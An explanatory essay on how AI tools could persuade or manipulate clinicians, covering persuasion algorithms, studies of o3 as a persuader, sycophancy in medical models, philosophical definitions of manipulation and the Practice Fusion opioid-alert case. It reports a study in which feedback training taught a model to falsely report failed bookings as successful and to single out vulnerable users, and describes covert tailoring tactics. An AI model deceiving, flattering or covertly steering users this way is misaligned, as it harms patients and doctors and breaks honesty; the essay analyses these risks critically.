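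The sender in these models still knows the prior, the list of possible types and what each type wants. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) drops all these assumptions. Its sender meets the same recipient repeatedly, knows neither the prior nor the recipient's payoffs, and sees only actions. It still achieves the square-root rate by experimenting in the early rounds and then settling on a policy that is close to the best.

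The algorithm succeeds because it doesn't estimate beliefs and values separately. A recipient's response to a message depends only on how often the sender uses that message in each state, so the algorithm varies those frequencies until it finds exactly where the response changes. The sceptical clinician in the earlier example expects 20 patients in 100 to benefit and treats when the probability of benefit is at least 0.6. This clinician follows the "treat" message as long as the company sends it for no more than one in six of the patients who won't benefit. A colleague who expects 30 in 100 to benefit and treats at 0.72 has the same limit. The first clinician is more doubtful about the drug and the second minds needless treatment more, but they respond identically, so the company doesn't need to tell them apart.

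Clinicians also have sources that the sender can't see, such as colleagues and guidelines. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, study a recipient who combines the sender's message with a signal from a private source. Their algorithm makes the sender's message gradually more favourable and searches for points where the recipient suddenly acts more often. Each jump occurs when one more of the possible private signals no longer stops the recipient from acting, and the size of the jump shows how common that signal is.

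Regret now grows with T to the power 3/4, so over 10,000 rounds it reaches about 1,000 treatments instead of 100. Independent sources therefore seem to slow the sender down without stopping it. The method covers only decisions with two options and assumes the private source never changes. The sender must also know the prior and the recipient's payoffs, and the computing time for the final policy grows exponentially.

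All these senders learn by sending real messages, some of which fail. The sender can avoid most of these failures by using the simulation that Harris and colleagues describe, which might be a machine-learning model that predicts users' behaviour. For each question, the sender submits a message policy and a message, and the simulation returns the action that this recipient would take. The clinician sees none of these questions. Since recipients are ordered from sceptical to receptive, each answer rules out everyone on one side of a point in that order, and ten well-chosen questions can separate about a thousand types. Harris and colleagues also analyse simulations that make mistakes and questions that cost money. A company would still have to build a simulation that resembles the real doctor.

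### Inferring beliefs from conversation

A chat tool receives much more information than a yes or a no. A doctor who asks whether a drug is safe for a patient who keeps falling has already shown a concern about low blood pressure. A language model might infer that concern, but it might also persuade the doctor without using it.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguished theory of mind from planning theory of mind in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires. Planning theory of mind means using that understanding to work out how to change someone's mind. The persuader in their experiments was either a person or o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025.

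The persuader chats with a target and tries to get it to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five. Moore and colleagues designed the games so that the target initially favours a different proposal from the persuader's. The target switches to the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but prefers yet another proposal if it learns all nine. The persuader therefore has to share some facts and withhold others, as the tool did when it answered the two cardiologists. In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the *hidden* condition, it has to ask or infer.

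The target was a computer program in the first experiment, a person playing a role with assigned values in the second, and a person with their own values in the third. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational program | Person | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
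| Person with assigned values | Person | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Person with own values | Person | 37% | 54% |

The program changed its choice only when a new fact made another proposal better for it. When o3 wasn't shown the program's values, it did no better than chance, because it disclosed too much. On average, o3 disclosed 5.3 facts per game after 4.7 questions, while human persuaders disclosed 2.5 facts after 6.1 questions.

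In the second experiment, o3 won half of the hidden games when the targets were people, and it asked 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program in 2% of those games. People could volunteer what they cared about, and they may have been more willing to go along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good. Judged by their assigned values, they almost never chose worse than the program would have, so they weren't simply making mistakes.

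The third experiment most closely resembles real persuasion but provides the weakest evidence. Only 23 hidden and 18 revealed games with o3 remained after exclusions, and the difference between them loses statistical significance under looser exclusion rules. o3 is also well behind current models, which may be better at finding out what a target wants.

Other researchers build a model of the user's beliefs into the system. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) have a language model infer the user's intention from what the user says, then whether the user is for, against or undecided, then the beliefs behind that attitude. The model then picks one of nine persuasion techniques. Beliefs take the form of short positive and negative statements. In the data that Ma and colleagues labelled, an objection stays on the list of beliefs until the persuader has dealt with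 it.

With this method, the small open model Qwen3-8B outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 by 22.8% at predicting beliefs and 17% at predicting strategies, but by only 1.2% at predicting whether the user was for or against. These figures measure agreement with labels that a language model drafted and people corrected. They don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

The two studies suggest that a model can persuade people without working out what they think, and that a purpose-built system can work it out fairly well. Neither shows that reading the target more accurately makes a system more persuasive, and neither involved clinicians. A specialist who changes her mind only for relevant facts might resemble the program, which o3 could persuade only when it was given the target's views. A tool with a file on each doctor would have those views. A hurried doctor with a question outside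 his field may be more like the human targets, in which case the tool might not need the file. An explicit belief model leaves a record that can be inspected, such as an entry that a doctor worries about the number of tablets, while the approach that worked for o3 does not.

### Adaptation that nobody intended

Developers can train a model on its users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a click or an accepted recommendation. If different kinds of users reward different answers, and the model can tell those users apart, training pushes it towards giving each kind of user the answers they reward. This happens even if nobody instructs the model to find out what users believe.

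Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on conversations that simulated users had rated up or down. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users rated it down for mentioning errors. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug, it learned to leave out the bad consequences. When they asked about politics, it inferred their opinions from their questions and agreed more and more strongly.

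In a therapy version of the experiment, most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the model for encouraging whatever they already wanted to do. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. This behaviour is hard to see in averages, and an inspector who read 50 conversations at random would have more than a one in three chance of seeing none from the vulnerable group.

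Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to change the behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes taught the chatbot subtler manipulation. The descriptions of the simulated users gave fairly obvious cues that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so the experiment shows that training can produce targeting but not how often it does so with real people.

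A clinical tool could learn similar behaviour. If the developer rewards it for recommendations that doctors accept, it may learn to suggest new drugs to doctors who are enthusiastic about them and to suggest waiting to doctors who are sceptical. Each doctor then gets less correction than before, though this isn't steering, because nobody has chosen a decision in advance. If the developer rewards prescriptions of one drug, the tool learns to steer doctors towards it, even if nobody at the company wrote a message policy.

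### How a clinician's own error comes back

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user expresses, whether or not that view is right. Two years after the experiment by Williams and colleagues, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how far much larger models defer to clinicians. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, they gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model worked on a case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis each time.

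The expert's reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain came from copying, because the expert's list contained the right answer. The misleading reasoning lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, dropped 29.8 points, while one configuration of Google's Gemini 3 Pro didn't drop at all.

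Models also repeated dangerous advice. The misleading clinician proposed tests and treatments that independent doctors had graded by potential harm. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once in 20 attempts, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8%. Lopez and colleagues call the general effect "content steering", though here the clinician is influencing the tool. They consider it harder to notice than open agreement because the tool repeats the clinician's own ideas in what looks like an independent analysis.

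A model that is harder to talk into a wrong diagnosis may also be harder to correct. GPT-4o switched every time when it had the wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one, but it also switched 97% of the time when it had the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 with more reasoning switched in only 6 to 7% of cases when the clinician argued for a wrong diagnosis, but they also switched in only 26 to 28% when the clinician argued for the right one.

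A clinician's stated title also affects how often a model adopts their answer. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), Zhu, Pan and colleagues gave three models 308 exam-style questions along with a clinician's answer, and changed only the clinician's title. When the clinician's answer differed from the model's own, GPT-4o adopted it 2.0% of the time if it came from a medical student and 12.8% if it came from a specialist. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, the figures were 3.5% and 14.4%. The third model, Qwen3.7-plus, showed a smaller difference. Correct answers from a student lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, as though the models treated the student's support as a reason for doubt.

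A claimed track record had a similar effect. GPT-4o adopted the physician's answer 18.8% of the time when told that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases, compared with 5.4% when it had no history. Reasons had a much larger effect than status. GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 1.2% of the time when given a wrong answer with no title or justification, and 31.2% of the time when the same wrong answer came with a plausible but invented justification. In a separate test with a physician who had a perfect record, GPT-4o reported almost the same confidence in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so the physician could not have used its confidence to spot the errors.

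A model can change its answer even when the clinician doesn't insist on a different one. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) offered 17 models alternative answers one at a time, as a doctor might when thinking aloud. On difficult cases from *JAMA* journals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points when it had started with the correct answer. When every option was wrong and the model should have kept rejecting them, its success rate fell by 29.5 points. Models that abandoned a "none of these" answer often switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. A tool like this is least reliable when the doctor hasn't yet thought of the right diagnosis, which is when a second opinion would help most.

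Clinicians risk treating the tool's agreement as new evidence. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure of a diagnosis and consults a colleague who agrees with 80% of correct diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the colleague's agreement raises the probability to 86%. Suppose the doctor consults a tool that agrees with every correct diagnosis and 97% of wrong ones, roughly as GPT-4o did when clinicians argued with it. Its agreement should raise the probability only to 61%. A doctor who mistakes the tool for an independent colleague will be 86% sure when they should be only 61% sure. If the medical record says that the AI tool agreed, the next clinician will also count its agreement as a separate opinion.

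A seller could take advantage of a sycophantic tool without altering it. If an advertisement or a sales visit has already made a doctor keen on a drug, the doctor's questions will reflect that enthusiasm, and the tool will tend to confirm it.

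## When does tailoring a message become manipulation?

A tool that estimates what a doctor believes can use that estimate in ways many people would call manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what the word means. Their definitions are easiest to compare using specific cases. In the four invented cases below, a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe the heart failure drug that the two cardiologists asked about.

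- Adapted summary: the tool gives a cardiologist the trial's results in the specialty's abbreviations, and gives a family doctor the same results in full words.
- One-sided evidence: the tool has learned that a doctor worries about low blood pressure. It writes about hospital stays and the single daily tablet, and leaves the blood pressure figure out. Everything it writes is true.
- Default order: the hospital's software opens a standard list of orders for heart failure, with the drug that the guideline recommends already ticked. The doctor can untick it.
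- Flattery or invented urgency: the tool praises the doctor's judgement, or says that the patient must start this week when no evidence supports a deadline.

Hardly anyone would object to the adapted summary or defend the invented deadline. The one-sided evidence and the default order are harder to judge, because the doctor reads nothing false.

### The main definitions

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), they mean influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The manipulator typically exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. A doctor's weakness might be a habit of reading only the first two lines of an answer, or the memory of one patient who did badly on a similar drug.

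Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for this definition because many people call them manipulative, yet they are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. This doesn't help with a teenager who nags for a phone, whose intention is obvious, but it fits clinical tools well. A doctor can see that a tool recommends a drug without knowing that the tool's owner chose that drug before the doctor asked.

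Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) instead focuses on the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. Noggle argues that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of these standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The one-sided evidence leaves the doctor with no false beliefs about the tablets, but the doctor's attention falls short because it is on tablets instead of blood pressure.

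Philosophers who take this approach disagree about which standard to apply. Noggle uses the manipulator's own, so a company that sincerely thought blood pressure unimportant wouldn't be manipulating the doctor by leaving it out of a message. Others use an objective standard, under which the company's sincerity makes no difference.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2015) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that an attempt to influence someone is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" calls for judgement and makes manipulation a matter of degree. In one example, officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple, when it would rise from 1 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein considers this mildly manipulative, though the lives it saved might justify it. Telling a doctor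 that "a fifth fewer" patients went to hospital similarly presents a relative change rather than an absolute one.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion by AI systems into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits their biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to impair their decision-making. The paper also separates harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. A tool that manipulates a doctor has harmed the doctor's decision-making even if the patient does well. An honest argument can still lead to harm, for example if it persuades someone to give a child a nutritious meal and nobody knows the child is allergic to it.

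Some writers see little inherent harm in personalisation. They think that giving people arguments in technical language they can't follow is manipulation disguised as reasoning, so a tool that adapts its summary to the reader is doing close to what it should. But they worry that personalisation can make manipulative techniques more effective, for example by directing frightening messages at anxious people.

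Applied to the four cases, the definitions give roughly these answers to whether the sender is manipulating the doctor:

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty belief, attention or emotion | Too little reflection | Exploited bias or misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted summary | No | No | No | No |
| One-sided evidence | Yes, unless the doctor knows how the tool selects | Yes | Probably | Yes, by omission |
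| Default order | Doubtful, since the tick is visible | No, if the drug suits the patient | Depends how carefully the doctor reads the list | Possibly, since it relies on inertia |
| Flattery the doctor sees through | No | Yes, because the attempt is enough | Mildly | Possibly |
| Invented urgency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company that sent the one-sided evidence could argue in its defence that doctors know every summary is selective, that it sincerely considers the blood pressure risk minor, and that the doctor thought carefully about what the tool wrote. These defences fail if the tool leaves out blood pressure only for doctors who worry about it, because the risk's importance to patients can't explain why only those doctors aren't told about it.

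### Defaults, nudges and hypernudges

The default order is a *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts people's behaviour without removing any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of organ donor forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations because people tend to keep it. They say one might call this beneficial manipulation, but might also object that it overrides people's own deliberation.

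A pre-ticked box saves a click for a doctor who reads the list and agrees with it, but it replaces a decision about the patient if the doctor signs without reading. Sunstein thinks nudges generally aren't manipulative, while El-Sayed and colleagues list default rules, along with cherry-picking, among the mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion. The hospital's use of the box is easiest to defend if a committee chose the drug openly, every doctor sees the same list, and unticking the box is easy.

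Software could instead arrange the list separately for each doctor. Karen Yeung calls this a *hypernudge*. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* (Faraoni, 2023) describes it as a nudge that a system keeps adjusting, using data about how the individual has responded so far. A cafeteria uses an ordinary nudge when it puts the salad in front of the dessert. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria were arranged differently for each person.

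A hypernudging order list might preselect the drug for doctors who rarely change defaults. For a doctor who dislikes being told what to do, it might leave the box empty and put the drug at the top. It might hold the suggestion until the end of a long clinic for a doctor who tends to stop objecting by then. The guideline and the drug are unchanged, and patients may benefit just as much. But doctors cannot tell from the screen why the list looks the way it does, and comparing it with a colleague's would show only that the two differ. If manipulation means hidden influence, personalising the default makes a doubtful case clearly manipulative.

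Faraoni assumes that such a system could build an extremely accurate profile of a person's biases, and supports this with legal and theoretical arguments, not experiments. The moral objection doesn't depend on that accuracy. A hospital that arranged the list using a crude guess about each doctor would still be trying to bypass the doctor's judgement.

### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

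Nobody told the chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues to single out vulnerable users. It learned to do so because those users rewarded it. Sunstein's definition requires an intentional manipulator, so it isn't obvious that the chatbot manipulated anyone. Carroll and colleagues address this problem by describing AI manipulation along four dimensions:

- incentive: whether changing people's beliefs or behaviour would increase the reward that the system gets in training;
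- intent: whether the system behaves as though it were planning how to affect people in order to reach an objective;
- covertness: how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them;
- harm: whether people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Tracing how a system's output leads to its reward can show whether it has an incentive to change a doctor's beliefs. If a developer rewards a tool for each prescription, the tool's message affects the doctor's belief, which affects the prescription and therefore the reward. The tool can then get more reward by changing what the doctor believes. If independent reviewers instead score each answer for accuracy, the reward no longer depends on the doctor's belief, but it does depend on the reviewers' beliefs.

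A system may have an incentive but never act on it, for instance because it had too little training to learn how. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat intent separately, without implying that the system has a mind. One sign of intent is that the system adapts to keep its influence. Suppose an auditor edits a doctor's file to suggest that the doctor worries about cost instead of blood pressure. If the tool switches to arguments about cost and still recommends the drug, it is behaving as though it had a plan. A tool that produced one lopsided answer by chance wouldn't do this. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires.

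If the developer rewards prescriptions, the invented deadline and the one-sided evidence look much alike on these dimensions. Both are covert, serve the tool's objective, and can harm the patient. The adapted summary may also have an incentive behind it, since doctors give better ratings to answers they can read quickly, but it harms nobody. The default order was the hospital's idea and is in plain view, so it scores low on covertness. Carroll and colleagues don't offer a formula for combining the dimensions, so their framework doesn't settle borderline cases.

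People can be responsible for manipulation even if the system they use has no intentions. Marcia Baron argues, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a manipulator needs only to aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. A company that rewards its tool for prescriptions and never checks how the tool gets them fits this description, even if nobody there wanted to mislead a doctor.

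A tool trained on doctors' approval is harder to classify, because nobody is using it to steer them toward a particular decision. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without regard for whether the method shows them any reasons. A tool that agrees with every doctor would still meet that definition.

### Can true statements manipulate?

People can manipulate each other without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop a friend from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

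The philosopher Claudia Mills argues that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers". The manipulator cares whether a reason works, and a bad one may work as well as a good one. A tool that ranks arguments by their predicted effect on a doctor selects them on the same basis. It will sometimes send an excellent argument, but only because that argument had the highest predicted effect. Its way of selecting messages can therefore be manipulative even if every message is true and relevant.

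Whether tailoring counts as manipulation also depends on what the doctor knows about the policy. In the theoretical example, the drug company told clinicians its policy and left them with accurate beliefs, so it wasn't manipulating them under any of the main definitions. A tool like this can still harm patients, and in the example some took a drug that couldn't help them.

### Does disclosure solve the problem?

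If manipulation is hidden influence, revealing the influence should end it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested how much disclosure protects people. In the study, 488 US adults asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful aim that it never revealed, such as pushing people towards risky financial decisions. For about half the participants, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the screen labelled manipulative replies, and these participants could open an explanation of the tactic and the aim behind it.

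Participants' belief in the claim the chatbot promoted rose by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the labels and 3.3 points with them. The labels had a larger effect on participants' opinion of the chatbot's ethics than on whether they planned to follow its advice, so some people may have acted on advice they distrusted.

These labels were better than any that a doctor is likely to see, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. The participants were also members of the public discussing everyday matters. A doctor would learn far less from a notice saying "this answer is personalised" than from the labels, because the notice doesn't reveal the sender's aim or the missing facts.

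Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that even complete disclosure would be enough. Sunstein argues that a person's consent can justify manipulating them, but transparency can't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. A deadline that the tool made up is still false even if a notice beside it mentions persuasive techniques.

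Carroll and colleagues give covertness more weight. They argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. This distinction seems too neat for medicine. A doctor who notices a tool's constant reminders and gives in to them late in the day hasn't agreed, but "coerced" is too strong.

A realistic standard is that the doctor's basic assumptions about a message be correct, since no sender could disclose everything that affects a reader, down to the psychology of fonts. A doctor who consults a reference tool assumes that it would mention a serious side effect, and the one-sided evidence exploits that assumption.

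### Does it matter if the aim is good for patients?

In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein recommends separating three questions: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway. A good aim is relevant to the third question. A salesman who manipulates someone into buying a car has still manipulated them, even if they end up loving the car. Many philosophers think that manipulation is usually wrong but that a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong.

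Such a benefit is plausible in medicine. Suppose a cardiologist once saw a patient collapse on a drug and has withheld similar drugs ever since, even from patients who would clearly gain from them. General reminders about the guideline haven't helped. The hospital's AI tool has inferred the reason from the cardiologist's questions and could write the message most likely to change the cardiologist's mind.

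One argument for sending the message is that the hospital can't avoid influencing the cardiologist. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, report that Richard Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging this way, since the context of a decision always influences people. For example, a surgeon describing an operation has to start with either the 90% of patients who survive or the 10% who die. This shows that the hospital has to choose what to say and how, but not that it's acceptable to choose a message for its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument with the example of a man on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door.

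A better argument is that the cardiologist's mistake harms patients every week, and a hospital that knows about it and says nothing is partly to blame. Baron regards manipulativeness as one of two opposite vices; the other is failing to offer helpful advice. Tailored advice may also work better. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research on nutrition education in which messages fitted to people's behaviour, needs and beliefs had advantages over generic ones, but it concerned people's own diets, so it is weak evidence about doctors.

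The usual objection to manipulating people for their own good is also weaker here. Sunstein traces the welfare objection to John Stuart Mill's view that people know their own interests best. The cardiologist is choosing for someone else, so Mill's view gives no reason to leave the mistaken belief alone. The cardiologist also still makes the final decision. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation typically leaves people to make their own choices, and so doesn't take away their autonomy. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher, replies that leaving the choice to the other person is part of what is wrong with manipulation, because the manipulator uses that person's reasoning for the manipulator's ends.

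Renzo's reply matters more when the person is supposed to be reasoning on a patient's behalf. Patients rely on their doctor to judge independently what hospitals, insurers and manufacturers want for them. If these organizations can get their way by exploiting what they know about the doctor, patients lose that protection. The hospital in the example means well, but an insurer could use the same profile of the cardiologist.

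Independence is also useful in practice, because a guideline that suits most patients will be wrong for some, and the hospital needs a doctor who can recognise the exceptions. A cardiologist who prescribes because of a reassuring story about tablets, and has never seen the blood pressure figure, won't know to hold back when the next patient keeps falling.

Carroll and colleagues point out that people can agree to be influenced, as when a student asks a system to help them learn more mathematics. A doctor could likewise ask a tool to find and correct their blind spots. But the patient hasn't agreed to anything, and may not know that the tool exists. One-sided tailoring also weakens the patient's consent to treatment, because that consent depends on what the doctor says about the drug. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines valid consent. A doctor who never saw the blood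 pressure figure can't pass it on, so the patient agrees to the drug on the same one-sided evidence.

These replies are reasons not to steer the cardiologist, but they still allow tailored correction. The tool can mention the collapse, say how often such events happen to patients like this one, give the drug's other risks and explain why it is raising the subject. It would then be using what it knows about the cardiologist to fill a gap in the evidence. This version may change fewer minds than a message designed purely for effect, and some patients would then miss a useful drug. How serious that loss is depends on how much more persuasive the hidden version is, which only experiments can show.

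### A practical test

A hospital or regulator can ask whether the sender would be willing to show the doctor the profile it holds on them, its aim, and the messages it sent to other doctors. The profile shows whether the sender is exploiting a weakness, the aim shows whether it decided in advance what the doctor should do, and the other messages show what it left out for this doctor. The test is close to Sunstein's point that people who have been manipulated often feel justifiably betrayed afterwards.

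The adapted summary passes, since no cardiologist would mind learning that the tool used abbreviations for cardiologists. The standard order list passes if the hospital is willing to tell doctors which drug it ticked and why. The personalised list probably fails, because the hospital would have to tell a doctor that it ticked the box because that doctor rarely unticks anything. The company behind the one-sided evidence would have to tell doctors who worry about blood pressure that the tool showed the figure only to colleagues who don't. The invented deadline fails because a doctor who asked where it came from would learn that it was made up.

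A sender can claim to be willing to share all three items, so the test is more reliable if doctors can ask for them. A sender who is open about a policy that is bad for patients would still pass. Since the doctor is deciding for someone else, the sender should be equally willing to let the doctor show the patient the same material.

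## Where are clinicians already targeted with tailored messages?

Drug companies have kept profiles of individual doctors for decades. In the United States, they can buy much of the information from data companies, which get records of filled prescriptions from pharmacies and link each one to the doctor who wrote it. The records don't include patients' names. The American Medical Association has earned money from this trade by licensing its Masterfile, a database of US physicians that helps data companies match prescriber numbers to names. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of these records in marketing.

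*Following the Script* (Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 2007) describes how sales representatives used prescription records. Ahari had been a representative for the drug company Eli Lilly. Companies ranked doctors from one to ten by how much they prescribed, and representatives gave most of their attention to those at the top. They also adapted their approach to each doctor's personality and opinions. When a doctor was sceptical about a drug, Ahari would bring journal articles that answered that doctor's particular doubts. If a doctor preferred a competitor's product, Ahari began by finding out why. The prescription records then showed whether the visits were working.

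Drug marketing probably does change prescribing, though most of the evidence is observational. Spurling and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2010. In 38 of them, doctors who had more contact with drug companies' information prescribed the promoted drugs more often, while 13 found no such link. However, representatives also choose to visit doctors who already prescribe a lot, which would produce the same pattern. Larkin and colleagues (2017) partly addressed this problem by studying 19 academic medical centres that restricted representatives' visits. Compared with similar doctors elsewhere, doctors at these centres reduced promoted drugs' share of their prescriptions by 1.67 percentage points from an initial 19.3%, or by about a twelfth. Visits also involve gifts and repeated reminders, so this reduction doesn't show how much tailoring contributes.

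### Software that chooses the next message

Many drug companies now use software to decide what a sales representative should do next, which the industry calls "next best action". The software combines a doctor's prescriptions with records of past visits, opened emails and clicked advertisements. It estimates how likely the doctor is to respond to each message through each channel, and recommends the combination most likely to get a response. If a doctor opens emails about side effects but ignores those about hospital admissions, it might suggest that the representative email new safety data before the next visit. It then uses the doctor's reaction to make its next recommendation.

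Most public descriptions of products that tailor messages to clinicians come from the companies that sell them. Doceree, which sells advertising aimed at clinicians, describes its product RepTwin as an AI-powered virtual representative that gives clinicians information about drugs by text, audio and video. Doceree's *Ad Placement Policy* (2025) describes another product, Spark, which uses AI to send real-time messages about drugs, clinical trials or help with a patient's costs, triggered by the clinical context. As Doceree describes it, Spark tailors messages more to the patient's situation than to the clinician's beliefs. These vendor descriptions are not evidence that the messages change prescribing.

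Medical reference services also collect information about doctors. WebMD's *Medscape Network Privacy Policy* covers medical news, clinical tools, continuing education, market research, sponsored programmes and advertising as one set of services for clinicians. The drug reference service epocrates says it may use information from third parties for communication, sales and advertising. Unlike pharmacy records, which show what a doctor decided to prescribe, searches on a reference service show what the doctor was unsure about before deciding, when a message has the best chance of making a difference.

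### Practice Fusion: an opioid maker pays for an alert

The best-documented case of a drug company shaping what software tells doctors involves Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company whose free electronic health record system had tens of thousands of clinicians as users. Practice Fusion earned money by selling drug companies alerts, which appeared when the patient on the screen met certain conditions and suggested a test or other step for the clinician to consider. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), Practice Fusion admits that it took payment from an opioid maker for an alert meant to raise the opioid maker's sales. The statement doesn't name the opioid maker, but it was Purdue Pharma, which sold OxyContin. Purdue pleaded guilty to its part in the scheme in November 2020, according to *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*, from the U.S. Attorney's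 Office, District of Vermont.

Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013. Early on, they considered using the health record to check whether patients had a history of substance abuse before they started long-term opioid treatment. They dropped that idea and developed an alert to sell more extended-release opioids. These drugs are highly addictive and suit only severe, constant pain that other treatments can't control. Doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids, and the average dose of Purdue's main product was falling. Practice Fusion proposed targeting patients who had never taken an opioid and those taking short-acting ones. A sales employee estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. The same employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

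Practice Fusion's clinical staff wrote drafts of the alert. Purdue's director of electronic marketing and the Practice Fusion employee who had closed the deal, neither of them a doctor, proposed changes to make prescriptions more likely. In January 2016 the marketing director asked for a box that clinicians could tick to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, expecting it to make them reconsider the patient's treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain, approved a change that listed these drugs as a treatment option.

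That March, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments and, if they did use opioids, to start with short-acting ones at the lowest effective dose. People working on the alert at both companies read the guideline but didn't build in its recommendations, even though the contract said that the project would follow national guidelines and wouldn't encourage the use of any Purdue product.

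Clinicians saw up to three messages:

- The first encouraged them to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
- The second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain. It appeared if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
- The third told them to make a treatment plan and offered a drop-down menu. Opioid therapy appeared there on an equal footing with physical therapy and acetaminophen, with extended-release opioids mentioned in brackets.

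The alert steered clinicians by drawing their attention to pain and presenting a treatment of last resort as one ordinary option among several. The menu contained nothing false and didn't name a Purdue product. *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, states that the companies presented the alerts to physicians as objective medical guidance. The executive admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from a company laptop.

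The alert was tailored mainly to the patient, because the patient's record determined when it appeared. Practice Fusion also agreed to send "awareness messages" about the alert to clinicians who prescribed short-acting opioids or anti-inflammatory painkillers. The admitted facts don't describe any attempt to estimate what individual doctors believed. The scheme needed only to show the alert in a part of the routine that doctors trusted, using a rule they couldn't see.

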